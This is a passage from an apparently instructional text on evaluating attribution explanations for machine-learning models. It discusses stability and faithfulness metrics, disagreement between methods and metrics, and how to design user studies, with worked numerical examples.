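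The other view is that the gradient accurately describes a model whose response changes abruptly. At (1,0.99), raising $x_1$ by 0.005 raises the score by 0.005, and raising $x_2$ by 0.005 does nothing. At (0.99,1) the reverse is true. An attribution meant to give these rates of change would be wrong if it stayed the same at both points. Yeh and colleagues accept that an explanation may vary because the model does, which is an objection to minimising sensitivity.

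The second view is right about what the gradient measures, but the applicant may want to know something else. Shapley values divide the whole score among the features, and those shares barely change. Instability is a fault of the method only if the attribution changes more than the quantity it is supposed to measure. When an attribution changes sharply, the analyst can check whether that quantity changed as much by altering the features at both points and rerunning the model, as above.

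Kiourti and colleagues propose a general way to separate the two sources of instability. They compare attributions only for inputs to which the model gives similar scores. If $F_y$ is the logit of the predicted class, an input $\tilde{x}$ counts as similar to $x$ when

$$|F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde{x})|\le\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|\tilde{x}-x\|_2\le\rho$$

Their measure is the average distance between the attributions of $x$ and those of inputs generated to resemble it. They train a separate generative adversarial network for each image $x$, in which one network generates pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from $x$.

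One study tested eight attribution methods on digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, using a well-trained and a badly trained model for each. The two X-ray models, for example, had accuracies of 94.5% and 76.5%. Under an existing sensitivity measure, integrated gradients ranked last on the well-trained photograph model and fourth on the badly trained one. Under the study's new measure, the methods ranked in the same order for well-trained and badly trained models.

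A steady ranking doesn't show that the measure has isolated the method's faults. In the $\max$ example the scores are identical, so the proposal would treat a real switch in the model as a fault of the gradient. The limit $\delta$ is also loose. Kiourti and colleagues show images generated with $\delta=5$, and a fall of 5 in one logit, with the others unchanged, would reduce a probability of 99.9% to 87%. The generator's training penalty, as printed, pushes the logit down towards that limit instead of keeping it close to the original. Comparing inputs with similar scores is a useful precaution, but it can't replace checking how the model responds.

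*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) summarises related stability measures from Agarwal and colleagues. These measures divide the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input, the model's internal representation or its logits. The internal representation is the most informative of the three here because it can change even when the output doesn't.

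### Stable and worthless

An explanation method that returns the same attributions for every input has a max-sensitivity of 0, the best possible value. For the model $\max(x_1,x_2)$, such a method could return (0.5,0.5) everywhere. At the input (1,0.2), this gives $x_2$ half the credit, although setting $x_2$ to 0 leaves the model's output unchanged. A stability result is therefore uninformative without a faithfulness result for the same method, model and inputs.

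Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, found the same problem with their Explanation Reliability Index. The index is

$$\mathrm{ERI}=\frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$, the drift, is the average distance between explanations before and after a change. The index has separate versions for input noise, redundant features, model updates, shifts in the data and successive moments in time. A constant explanation scored a perfect 1 for stability over time, but its features had no predictive value ($R^2$ of about 0, where 1 is perfect). The gradient times the input scored only 0.21 for stability, with an $R^2$ of 0.87.

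The main experiments used brain-wave recordings, motion data from smartphones, Norwegian electricity demand and small photographs, with ten random seeds. These are some of the drifts for electricity demand, where lower means more stable:

| Method | Input noise | Model updates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.998 | 0.931 | 0.949 |
| SHAP | 0.977 | 0.559 | 0.875 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.997 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
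| MCIR | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random values | 6.356 | 0.444 | 0.006 |

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that popular methods are often unreliable. The table is weak evidence for this, because random values scored as more stable than IG under model updates and almost perfectly stable over time. MCIR is their own method, and its drift is zero by construction. Elsewhere they report a drift of −0.29 for SHAP, but an average distance cannot be negative.

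The index also depends on units. Between the two points of the $\max$ example, the drift is 1.41 for the gradient and 0.014 for Shapley values, which gives indices of 0.41 and 0.99. If the score ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the Shapley drift would be 1.41 and its index would also fall to 0.41. Dividing each attribution by its overall size before comparing removes this dependence. The five versions of the index are a good list of things to test, but the published rankings aren't a sound basis for choosing a method.

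Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures*, tested max-sensitivity and its average version. They expected both measures to give 0 for explanations read off a decision tree, whose reasoning is known, and 1 for explanations made of random noise. Both gave 0 for the decision tree, but for random noise they gave 0.011 and 0.010, close to perfect stability. The researchers conclude that both measures are unreliable.

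This result probably reflects how the software ran the test more than the formulas. Two independent noise heatmaps of 1,000 pixels, drawn with the test's standard deviation of 1, would typically be about 45 apart. A distance of 0.011 suggests that the software rescaled the values or reused the same noise, and an expected value of 1 doesn't follow from the formula either. This discrepancy is a good reason to run two controls with any stability software: a constant explanation, which should score perfectly, and fresh noise for every input, which should score very badly.

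### Smoothing as a remedy

Averaging an explanation over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, can make it more stable. Yeh and colleagues prove that the max-sensitivity of a smoothed explanation is at most the average max-sensitivity of the explanations that went into it. They also show that smoothing can reduce infidelity under certain conditions. On handwritten digits, smoothing lowered the gradient's sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. But on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it left the sensitivity of the gradient multiplied by the input at 1.15.

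The $\max$ example shows how smoothing can improve both. With noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1, the smoothed gradient at (1,0.99) is about (0.53,0.47), and the ratio for the move to (0.99,1) falls from 100 to 5.6. Now lower one feature by 0.1 at a time and compare the predicted falls in the score with the real ones:

| Feature lowered by 0.1 | Actual fall | Gradient predicts | Smoothed gradient predicts |
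|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.053 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.047 |
| Average squared error | | 0.0041 | 0.0020 |

Smoothing halves the infidelity for these changes, but it introduces error for changes of 0.005, where the plain gradient is exactly right. The smoothed gradient therefore measures how the score responds on average near this input rather than at the input itself, and the report should state the noise level.

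Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method they tested but the least faithful. Bansal and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained to withstand small adversarial changes to the image. Smoothing the ordinary network's heatmaps made them up to 1.4 times more similar to the other network's, so smoothing can hide real differences between models.

Changing the model can also make heatmaps steadier. In the same study, the gradients of adversarially trained networks were far less sensitive to noise. However, the adversarially trained ResNet was much less accurate than the ordinary one (56% compared with 76%).

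### Seeds and settings

Bansal and colleagues also made an early systematic study of how random seeds and settings affect heatmaps, using 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly. LIME's heatmaps changed with the random seed, and other methods' heatmaps changed with the number of samples, the blur radius or the size of the occlusion patch. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, occlusion patches of up to 29 pixels gave blank heatmaps because they covered too little of the ball to affect the prediction.

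Averages over a dataset can hide how much the explanation for a single image varies with the random seed, because random errors in different images largely cancel. Changing the number of image regions that LIME uses caused 130 times as much variation in its average insertion score as changing the seed, but the seed may still matter for a single image.

Variation across seeds is only sampling error, but variation across settings may reflect real differences in what is being measured. For example, a larger patch measures the effect of removing more of the image. An analyst should therefore average over seeds but report each setting separately.

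Conti and colleagues ran LIME, SHAP and DiCE 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets. DiCE bases its explanations on altered inputs that change the prediction. The researchers estimated how much the score distributions of features next to each other in the ranking overlapped, and counted how many top features remained clearly separated, a number they call k-stability. SHAP generally did best, and on two of the datasets its values were nearly identical across runs. DiCE was sometimes close to random.

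The overlap between two features' attributions across runs shows how reliably a single run ranks them, but a ranking based on averages can be much more reliable. Suppose two features have mean attributions of 0.30 and 0.25 over 50 runs, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the values vary independently and follow a bell curve, a single run reverses their order 24% of the time. The difference between the means has a standard error of only 0.01, so the averaged ranking is quite certain.

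### Retraining the model

If $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, retraining can switch the model from $f=x_1$ to $f=x_2$ without changing its predictions. The correct attribution at the input (1,1) then changes from (1,0) to (0,1).

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a general version of this. If equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to every model, stay the same for all of them, and still put one feature ahead of the other.

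They also measured how much of the instability comes from the models by training 20 neural networks on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features and ranking the features by average SHAP value. They called a pair of features unstable if its order differed in more than 10% of comparisons.

| What varied | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| 20 retrained networks | 87% |
| SHAP's background sample of 50 cases, with one network | 11% |
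| SHAP's background sample of 200 cases, with one network | 4% |

Most of the variation therefore came from retraining, not SHAP. The 87% may be too high, because each new seed also changed the test cases. When Caraker and colleagues fixed the test cases in a similar experiment with decision-tree models, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%.

In a simulation with 25 lending models, the main reason given for rejection depended on the model for 43% of rejected applicants. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 models, and reporting correlated features as an interchangeable group when their order is unstable. For one closely related pair in the breast cancer data, reversals fell from 45% with single models to 30% with averages of 25 and to zero with averages of 50. The zero is uninformative because there were only 50 models to average. An average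 describes a family of models, so an auditor who has to explain the deployed model still needs that model's own attribution.

In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) treat similar explanations across retrained networks as a sign of quality. They train five networks on different parts of the data, then compare the explanations for an image from a network that trained on it and one that didn't. The explanations should be similar if both networks are right about the image and differ if only one is. On ImageNet, RISE did better than the gradient on both criteria, while SmoothGrad did worse, so smoothing against input noise doesn't guarantee stability under retraining.

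Their distance is one minus the absolute rank correlation, so a completely reversed ranking counts as no change. The gradient in the $\max$ example would get a perfect score. A signed correlation avoids this problem.

Stability under retraining also depends on the method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared heatmaps for chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning, a second stage of training. They kept only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. The table gives the overlap between the highlighted areas before and after, where 1 means identical:

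| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

InceptionV3 looks most stable with one method and DenseNet201 with the other, so anyone claiming that a network's explanations are stable has to specify the method. The overlaps also need to be compared with chance, because larger areas overlap more even by chance. Two unrelated areas that each cover 80% of the image have an expected overlap of about 0.67, compared with 0.18 if they each cover 30%. Fine-tuning may also have changed what the networks rely on, in which case the heatmaps should have changed too.

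### Realistic shifts

The best way to test an explanation's stability under a lower scanner dose, a new camera or a different hospital is to use paired images, such as scans of the same object at two doses. If pairs aren't available, an analyst can simulate the lower dose with noise that matches the scanner's. Noise with the same strength in every pixel doesn't represent these changes well. The section on medicine covers consistency tests on mammograms.

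The analyst compares attributions for pairs of scans at two doses that have the same predicted class and similar scores, using repeated scans at one dose as the benchmark. Pairs with different predictions are grouped separately, because a faithful attribution may have to change when the prediction does. If the attribution moves from a lesion to the background at the lower dose, the analyst can remove each region and rerun the network to check whether the network's reliance has moved too. If it has, the change in attribution reflects a problem with the network.

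Comparing average attributions before and after a shift, as the reliability index does, can miss a complete reversal of the individual explanations. Suppose the attributions for two patients are (1,0) and (0,1) on the old scanner and (0,1) and (1,0) on the new one. The average is (0.5,0.5) on both scanners, so the measured drift is zero, although both explanations have reversed.

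## What to do when methods or metrics disagree

Different attribution methods often produce different lists of important features for the same prediction. The tests in the earlier sections may not settle which list to use, because their results can conflict too.

### How often methods disagree, and what people do about it

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared whether the methods agreed on the top features, the signs and order of those features, and the relative order of particular features such as salary and credit score. Different values for the same feature didn't bother them, since 24 thought values from different methods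 weren't comparable.

Krishna and colleagues defined six measures based on these concerns. Suppose one method explains a loan denial with debt (0.9), bankruptcy (0.6) and income (−0.4), and another with debt (0.5), income (−0.3) and bankruptcy (−0.2). The measures rank features by the absolute value of their attributions, and all other features rank lower than these three.

| Measure | What it compares | Value here |
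|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three features that both lists contain | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both contain with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both contain in the same position | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Order of a chosen set of features (here these three) | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs from that set in the same order | 0.67 |

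"The methods agreed" could therefore describe a score anywhere from 0.33 to 1 for the same two explanations. Lists can also agree by chance. If a model has only seven features, any two top-five lists share at least three of them, and random lists have an average feature agreement of 0.71.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and several types of model, and found frequent disagreement across all of them. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

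### Finding out whether the conflict is real

One of the interviewed data scientists had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation. Two correct explanations can disagree like this if they use different reference inputs. Suppose that each past bankruptcy adds 0.5 to the logit for denial, and the applicant has had one. Compared with someone who has had none, the bankruptcy contributes +0.5. Compared with the average rejected applicant, who has had 1.4, it contributes −0.2.

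The following steps separate such cases from real conflicts.

1. Check that both methods explain the same score of the same model. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, warn that TreeSHAP explains the probability, not the logit, for classifiers from the popular library scikit-learn.
2. Put the attributions in the same unit, for example by adding up token attributions to get word attributions.
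3. Rerun both methods with the same reference input, and fill in removed features from it.
4. Measure the numerical error. Repeat sampled methods with new seeds, and double the number of steps for IG. If income leads debt by 0.03 and the standard error of that difference is 0.05, the method hasn't established an order that another method could contradict.
5. Run both programs on a simple weighted sum of features to catch software errors. Selbæk and Hammer found that the standard LIME software stores two copies of its coefficients for regression models, one with the signs reversed, and that the obvious way to read them gives the reversed copy.
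6. If the methods still disagree, write down what each attribution predicts about the model, and run the model to check.

For $3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, IG and occlusion disagree even with the same zero reference, but both make correct predictions. IG's attributions add up to the total score, and each occlusion attribution gives the effect of removing one feature. The analyst can use whichever fits the question. If an attribution's own prediction fails, the attribution is wrong, even if many other methods agree with it.

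*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. This may reduce confusion, but it changes the model and doesn't help explain an existing one. The GPT-2 experiment showed that agreement isn't strong evidence of faithfulness, and training for agreement makes that evidence even weaker.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) shows that attributions from methods that are both complete, like IG, and linear can fail to improve on random guessing about how the model behaves. A method is linear if its attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. The result also assumes a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further off, an assumption that neural networks easily satisfy.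 People often summarise the result as "SHAP and IG are no better than random guessing", which is broader than what the paper proves.

Two models with one feature each show why. Let the input be $x = 1$ and the reference 0. Model $f$ is $f(x) = x$. Model $g$ rises twice as fast, reaches 1.5 at $x = 0.75$, and then falls just as steeply, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Both models output 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But a small increase in $x$ raises $f$ and lowers $g$.

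Any rule that uses only the attribution to predict whether the score will rise has a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. If the rule predicts "rise" with probability $p$ when the attribution is 1, it is correct for $f$ with probability $p$ (its sensitivity) and for $g$ with probability $1-p$ (its specificity). The same construction works for one feature of a larger model, because adding a term that depends on a single feature changes only that feature's attribution under IG or interventional SHAP.

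The theorem is a worst-case result, showing that models like $f$ and $g$ exist, not that a particular trained network is like them. It also doesn't make the attribution of 1 wrong, since both scores are 1 point above the reference. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because it isn't complete. Here the gradient distinguishes the models, with values of 1 and −2.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly. One extra evaluation is enough here, because at $x = 1.05$ the output of $f$ is 1.05 and that of $g$ is 0.90.

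### Metrics can disagree about which method is better

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested metrics used to evaluate attribution methods. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and compared four attribution methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images. One metric removed up to 100 pixels, starting with the most important, and averaged the fall in the network's score. A second started with the least important, so a smaller fall was better. A third removed single pixels and correlated the falls with the attributions.

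They first asked whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on different images. Krippendorff's alpha measures this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, so identical rankings give a value of 1 and random ones give about 0. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

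The average scores nevertheless had very narrow confidence intervals. If one method scores higher than another on 60% of 10,000 images, it is almost certainly better more often than not, but it will still give the worse explanation for about 40% of new images. A benchmark average can therefore help in choosing a default method, but it is weak evidence that a particular heatmap is faithful.

The metrics also gave contradictory rankings. When the most important pixels were replaced first, gradient times input did best with the mean colour as the replacement, and SHAP did best with random colours. When the least important pixels were replaced first, gradient times input came last, and the edge detector, which doesn't use the network, was among the best. The edge detector gives low values to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information.

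Across images, the correlation between the single-pixel metric and the most-important-first metric ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method. The most-important-first and least-important-first metrics had positive correlations, from 0.11 to 0.77, but these seem to be correlations of the raw scores. If so, a method tended to do badly by one metric on the images where it did well by the other, because a large fall in the model's output is good when the most important pixels are removed first and bad when the least important are. A likely reason is that some predictions are fragile and collapse whichever pixels are removed.

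Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and don't claim their figures apply elsewhere. They recommend using several metrics and checking their reliability on one's own data. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* found that metrics also disagree on tabular data.

### Rankings may not carry over to another network

Most evidence about attribution methods for images comes from convolutional networks. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and use attention to combine information across them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and seven transformers or hybrids, using the same 1,000 photographs.

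The table shows two of their measures for four of the networks. The first is the share of hits in the pointing game, with a box around the object as the target. The second is the share of total attribution that falls within the object's exact outline. Random heatmaps would score about 0.6 and 0.18.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
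| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.45 |

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ did well in the pointing game on ResNet-50 but fell below chance on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation. Grad-CAM++ also fell below chance on ViT-B/16, the standard vision transformer. The rank correlation between two networks' pointing-game rankings averaged 0.35 over all pairs, where 1 means identical rankings, and was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2.

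Both measures depend on human annotations, so a low score might only mean that the network relies on the background. That's unlikely for EfficientViT-B2, because VarGrad and SmoothGrad still highlighted the object for that network. Nishankar and colleagues found that the features in its last layer were spread much more evenly across the image than Swin-B's, which would make it hard for Grad-CAM to locate the object. The networks also range in size from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the differences in their results may not all come from their design.

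The benchmark also used faithfulness correlation, but the scores did not differ significantly between methods (p = 0.57). Nishankar and colleagues say that this result applies only to their settings, which may well explain it. Each removal changed less than half a percent of the image, and there were only 20 removals per image. The measured correlations varied between images by 0.22 to 0.25, which is close to the standard deviation of about 0.23 expected from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers. Nishankar and colleagues also took absolute values of the attributions, which puts methods with meaningful signs at a disadvantage.

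An analyst who works with a transformer should therefore test the planned method on that transformer, even if it leads every benchmark on ResNet-50.

### Poor explanation or non-additive model?

All methods may score badly because the model depends on combinations of features that no list of separate contributions can describe. Selbæk and Hammer's test, designed for tabular data, can reveal this. It turns an explanation into one curve per feature, showing the feature's average effect at each value. It then adds up the curves to approximate the model's predictions on new data, and measures how much of the variation in those predictions the sums reproduce ($R^2$).

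They compare this with the additive share, the part of the variation that a sum of single-feature curves can capture. Take $3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ with independent features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The score has a variance of 3. The best sum of single-feature curves, $3x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 0.5$, has a variance of 2.75, so the additive share is 92%. An explanation with an $R^2$ of 0.90 is close to that limit, and one with 0.60 is poor. If the score is instead 1 when exactly one of two such features is 1, and 0 otherwise, the additive share is zero. Every additive explanation would then get low results because of the model's structure, and the analyst should explain the features jointly.

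The additive share is a true upper limit only if the features are independent. Partial dependence defines this share, but on 13 real datasets, 48% of the results for other methods exceeded it. Selbæk and Hammer suggest a simple check in which a regression rescales each partial dependence curve. Rescaling hardly helped when the features were independent, but it raised the $R^2$ for a neural network by 59% when the correlation between features was 0.85. The test also averages over a dataset, so it can't show whether the explanation of one prediction is good.

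They also tested the metrics by damaging explanations in known ways. They added noise to the curves or shuffled each curve's values, then measured the fraction of cases in which a metric rated the intact version better, where chance is 0.5.

| Metric | Moderate noise | Shuffled | Average of all four levels of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rebuilt predictions | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
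| Max-sensitivity | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Infidelity | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Sparseness (how concentrated the attributions are) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Complexity (how spread out they are; lower counts as better) | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Infidelity usually gave the shuffled explanation the better score, and sparseness and complexity usually gave the damaged explanation the better score, however it was damaged. Noise tends to inflate a few attributions, which makes the explanation look more concentrated. Benchmarks that treat concentration as a sign of quality can therefore give better scores to explanations that contain errors.

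Faithfulness correlation did best here, although its scores didn't distinguish between the methods in the image benchmark. Selbæk and Hammer used 50 random subsets, each with 30% of the features. A metric's reliability therefore depends on its settings and data, so it makes sense to repeat this damage test before relying on a metric. A good result isn't sufficient, though. Max-sensitivity did well because noise makes explanations jagged, but it also gives good scores to explanations that are the same for every input.

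### What a faithfulness test consists of

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that many metrics disagree because they test different claims. They divide a test into three parts: the comparisons, which are the altered inputs on which it runs the model; the assessment rule, which says what counts as a good response; and the aggregation rule, which combines the assessments into one number. They describe eight existing metrics this way, including these four:

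| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared gap between predicted and actual fall | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Predicted and actual fall, as a pair | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The chosen features removed | A larger fall is better | None needed |
| Sufficiency | Only the chosen features kept | A smaller fall is better | None needed |

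They also construct a model for which three of these metrics each prefer a different explanation. It has four features, and its score is 20 when all are present. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. With only two features present, the scores are:

| Features present | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

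Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use each explanation's two highest-ranked features, and infidelity removes one feature at a time. The best value in each column is in bold.

| Explanation | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = (12,3,2,1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| Q = (2,4,3,1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
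| R = (2,1,4,3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Keeping only Q's pair of features leaves a score of 7, and keeping only R's leaves 6, so Q does better on sufficiency. Removing Q's pair leaves 5, and removing R's leaves 1, so R does better on comprehensiveness. Neither result has measurement error, and more data wouldn't change either one. The rankings differ because Q's pair supports the prediction better on its own, while the prediction depends more on R's pair.

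Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness requires a claim about the model to be accurate but doesn't determine which claim. That choice must be justified by how the explanation is used: what kind of statement it makes, what rules govern it, and what purpose it serves. In their example, the notice a lender sends after refusing credit, these reasons support some choices of reference but leave open how to treat interacting factors. Their approach therefore narrows the choice of test but doesn't always settle it.

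The same reasoning works for other uses:

| Use | Claim that has to be true | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer looks for a shortcut | The prediction depends on the highlighted region | Remove the region |
| A doctor reads only the highlighted part of a report | That part is enough for the prediction | Keep only that part |
| An auditor quotes the effect of single features | Each number predicts what happens if that feature is removed | Infidelity for single features |

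How the explanations will be used should also determine how scores are aggregated across cases. If people will act on each explanation separately, the share of cases in which the method fails badly is more informative than the average score.

### Report several metrics, choose one, or average them

Reporting several metrics is honest, and Tomsett and colleagues found that a single metric can mislead. But when every method scores best on at least one metric, readers can't tell from the results which method to use, and authors can emphasise whichever metric they prefer.

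Averaging the ranks produces one winner, but the winner may depend on which metrics are included. In the example above, the average ranks are 2.33 for P, 1.67 for Q and 2 for R, so Q wins. If the analyst adds two more removal metrics that rank the explanations as comprehensiveness does, the averages become 2.6, 1.8 and 1.6, and R wins even though the explanations haven't changed. Averaging the attributions themselves can lose the properties of both methods. The average of IG's (3,1,1) and occlusion's (3,2,2) is (3,1.5,1.5), which doesn't add up to the score of 5, as IG's attributions do, or give the effect of removing $x_2$, as occlusion's do.

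Averaging makes sense for repeated measurements of the same claim, such as infidelity computed with several random seeds. Replacement values are harder to classify, and Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether differences in how features are removed reflect different claims or measurement error. If the explanation's intended use gives no reason to prefer replacing features with grey over blurring them, it's safer to report the result for each.

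Choosing one main metric in advance, based on the use, is the best of the three options, provided that the report also includes the others. Choosing it after seeing the results can make equally good methods appear to differ. Suppose an analyst compares two equally good methods using three metrics and four replacement values, testing each time whether the favoured method is better at the 5% level. If the 12 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. The chance would be lower if the metrics were related, but a reader who sees only the significant result can't tell that there were other tests.

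Real differences between metrics make it even easier to report only favorable results. Using only numbers from the paper that benchmarks 13 methods, someone promoting Grad-CAM could report the pointing game on Swin-B, where Grad-CAM scores 1.00 and VarGrad 0.71. Someone promoting VarGrad could instead report the results for exact outlines on EfficientViT-B2, where it scores 0.57 and Grad-CAM 0.27.

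Confirming the result on new images protects against lucky samples but not against choosing a metric that favours one method, because a metric that does so systematically will favour that method on the new images too. The analyst should write down the main metric, its settings and the reason for choosing it before computing any results. If the choice has to change later, for example because the metric fails the damage test, the report should give both the original and new results.

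## Testing whether explanations help people

A faithful and stable attribution can still be useless to the person who sees it. A doctor who has already spotted the pneumonia gains nothing from a heatmap that highlights the same lung, and one who hasn't may not know what the bright patch means. Deletion curves and infidelity can't detect either problem, because they only compare the attribution with the network.

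In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether some computed metrics could replace studies with people. They compared participants' confidence in the network's predictions with three measures of how well Grad-CAM heatmaps locate the object in a photograph, and found correlations close to zero. All three measures rely on human annotations, so deletion or infidelity scores, which don't, might predict usefulness better, but showing that would require a study with people.

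### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides evaluations into three levels. The table shows how they apply to a network that reads chest X-rays.

| Level | Who does what | Example | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | No people; a computed measure | Deletion curve | The ranking matches the network's behaviour |
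| Human-grounded | People, often without expertise, do a simplified task | Guess the network's output from the heatmap | People can extract information from the heatmap |
| Application-grounded | Real users do the real task | Radiologists diagnose patients | The heatmap helps radiologists diagnose |

Computed measures take few resources, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once studies with people have validated them. They also accept such measures when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

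Simplified tasks allow larger samples because the participants don't have to be experts. In forward simulation, participants see an input and its explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Participants can also choose which of two explanations looks better, but this mostly measures plausibility.

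Testing explanations on real tasks gives the strongest evidence but costs the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest also measuring how much explanations written by other people help, which shows how much improvement is realistic. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) put usefulness last in their framework for medical imaging because only studies with medical professionals can assess it.

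### Designing the study

1. Name the user, the task and the decision. "Radiologists decide whether an X-ray shows pneumonia" can be tested. "Clinicians understand the model" is too vague.

2. Assign people at random to three arms: no AI, the prediction only, and the prediction with its explanation. If everyone works in all three arms, randomise the order and which cases appear in which arm. A fourth arm with fake explanations can show whether their content matters. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this for 10 cases by shuffling which contribution belonged to which feature, without telling the doctors.

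3. Include enough cases where the model is wrong to analyse them separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases with correct advice, and acknowledges that incorrect advice could impair people's performance.

4. Choose the main outcome, usually accuracy or time. Report accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions, because explanations can affect the two in opposite directions.

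5. Calculate how many people and cases the study needs.

6. Pre-register the study, which means publishing the hypothesis, main outcome, sample size and analysis before collecting data.

Cases with wrong predictions reveal over-reliance, which is accepting the model's advice when it is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that under-reliance, or rejecting good advice, can also harm clinical performance. Suppose a study of a yes-or-no diagnosis gives these results:

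| Arm | Accuracy when the model is right | Accuracy when the model is wrong | Overall, model 90% accurate | Overall, model 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 60% | 78.0% | 74.0% |
| Prediction only | 90% | 45% | 85.5% | 76.5% |
| Prediction with explanation | 94% | 30% | 87.6% | 74.8% |

The explanation makes people follow the model more often, whether it is right or wrong. That raises overall accuracy by 2.1 points if the model is right 90% of the time, but lowers it by 1.7 points at a hospital where the model is right only 70% of the time. The break-even point is a model accuracy of 79%. A study that tested only correct advice would have found a gain of 4 points and missed the harm the explanation does when the model is wrong.

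The sample size depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, $\delta$. If each person works both with and without explanations, and the individual differences in accuracy have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the required number of people is roughly

$$n \approx 7.85\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

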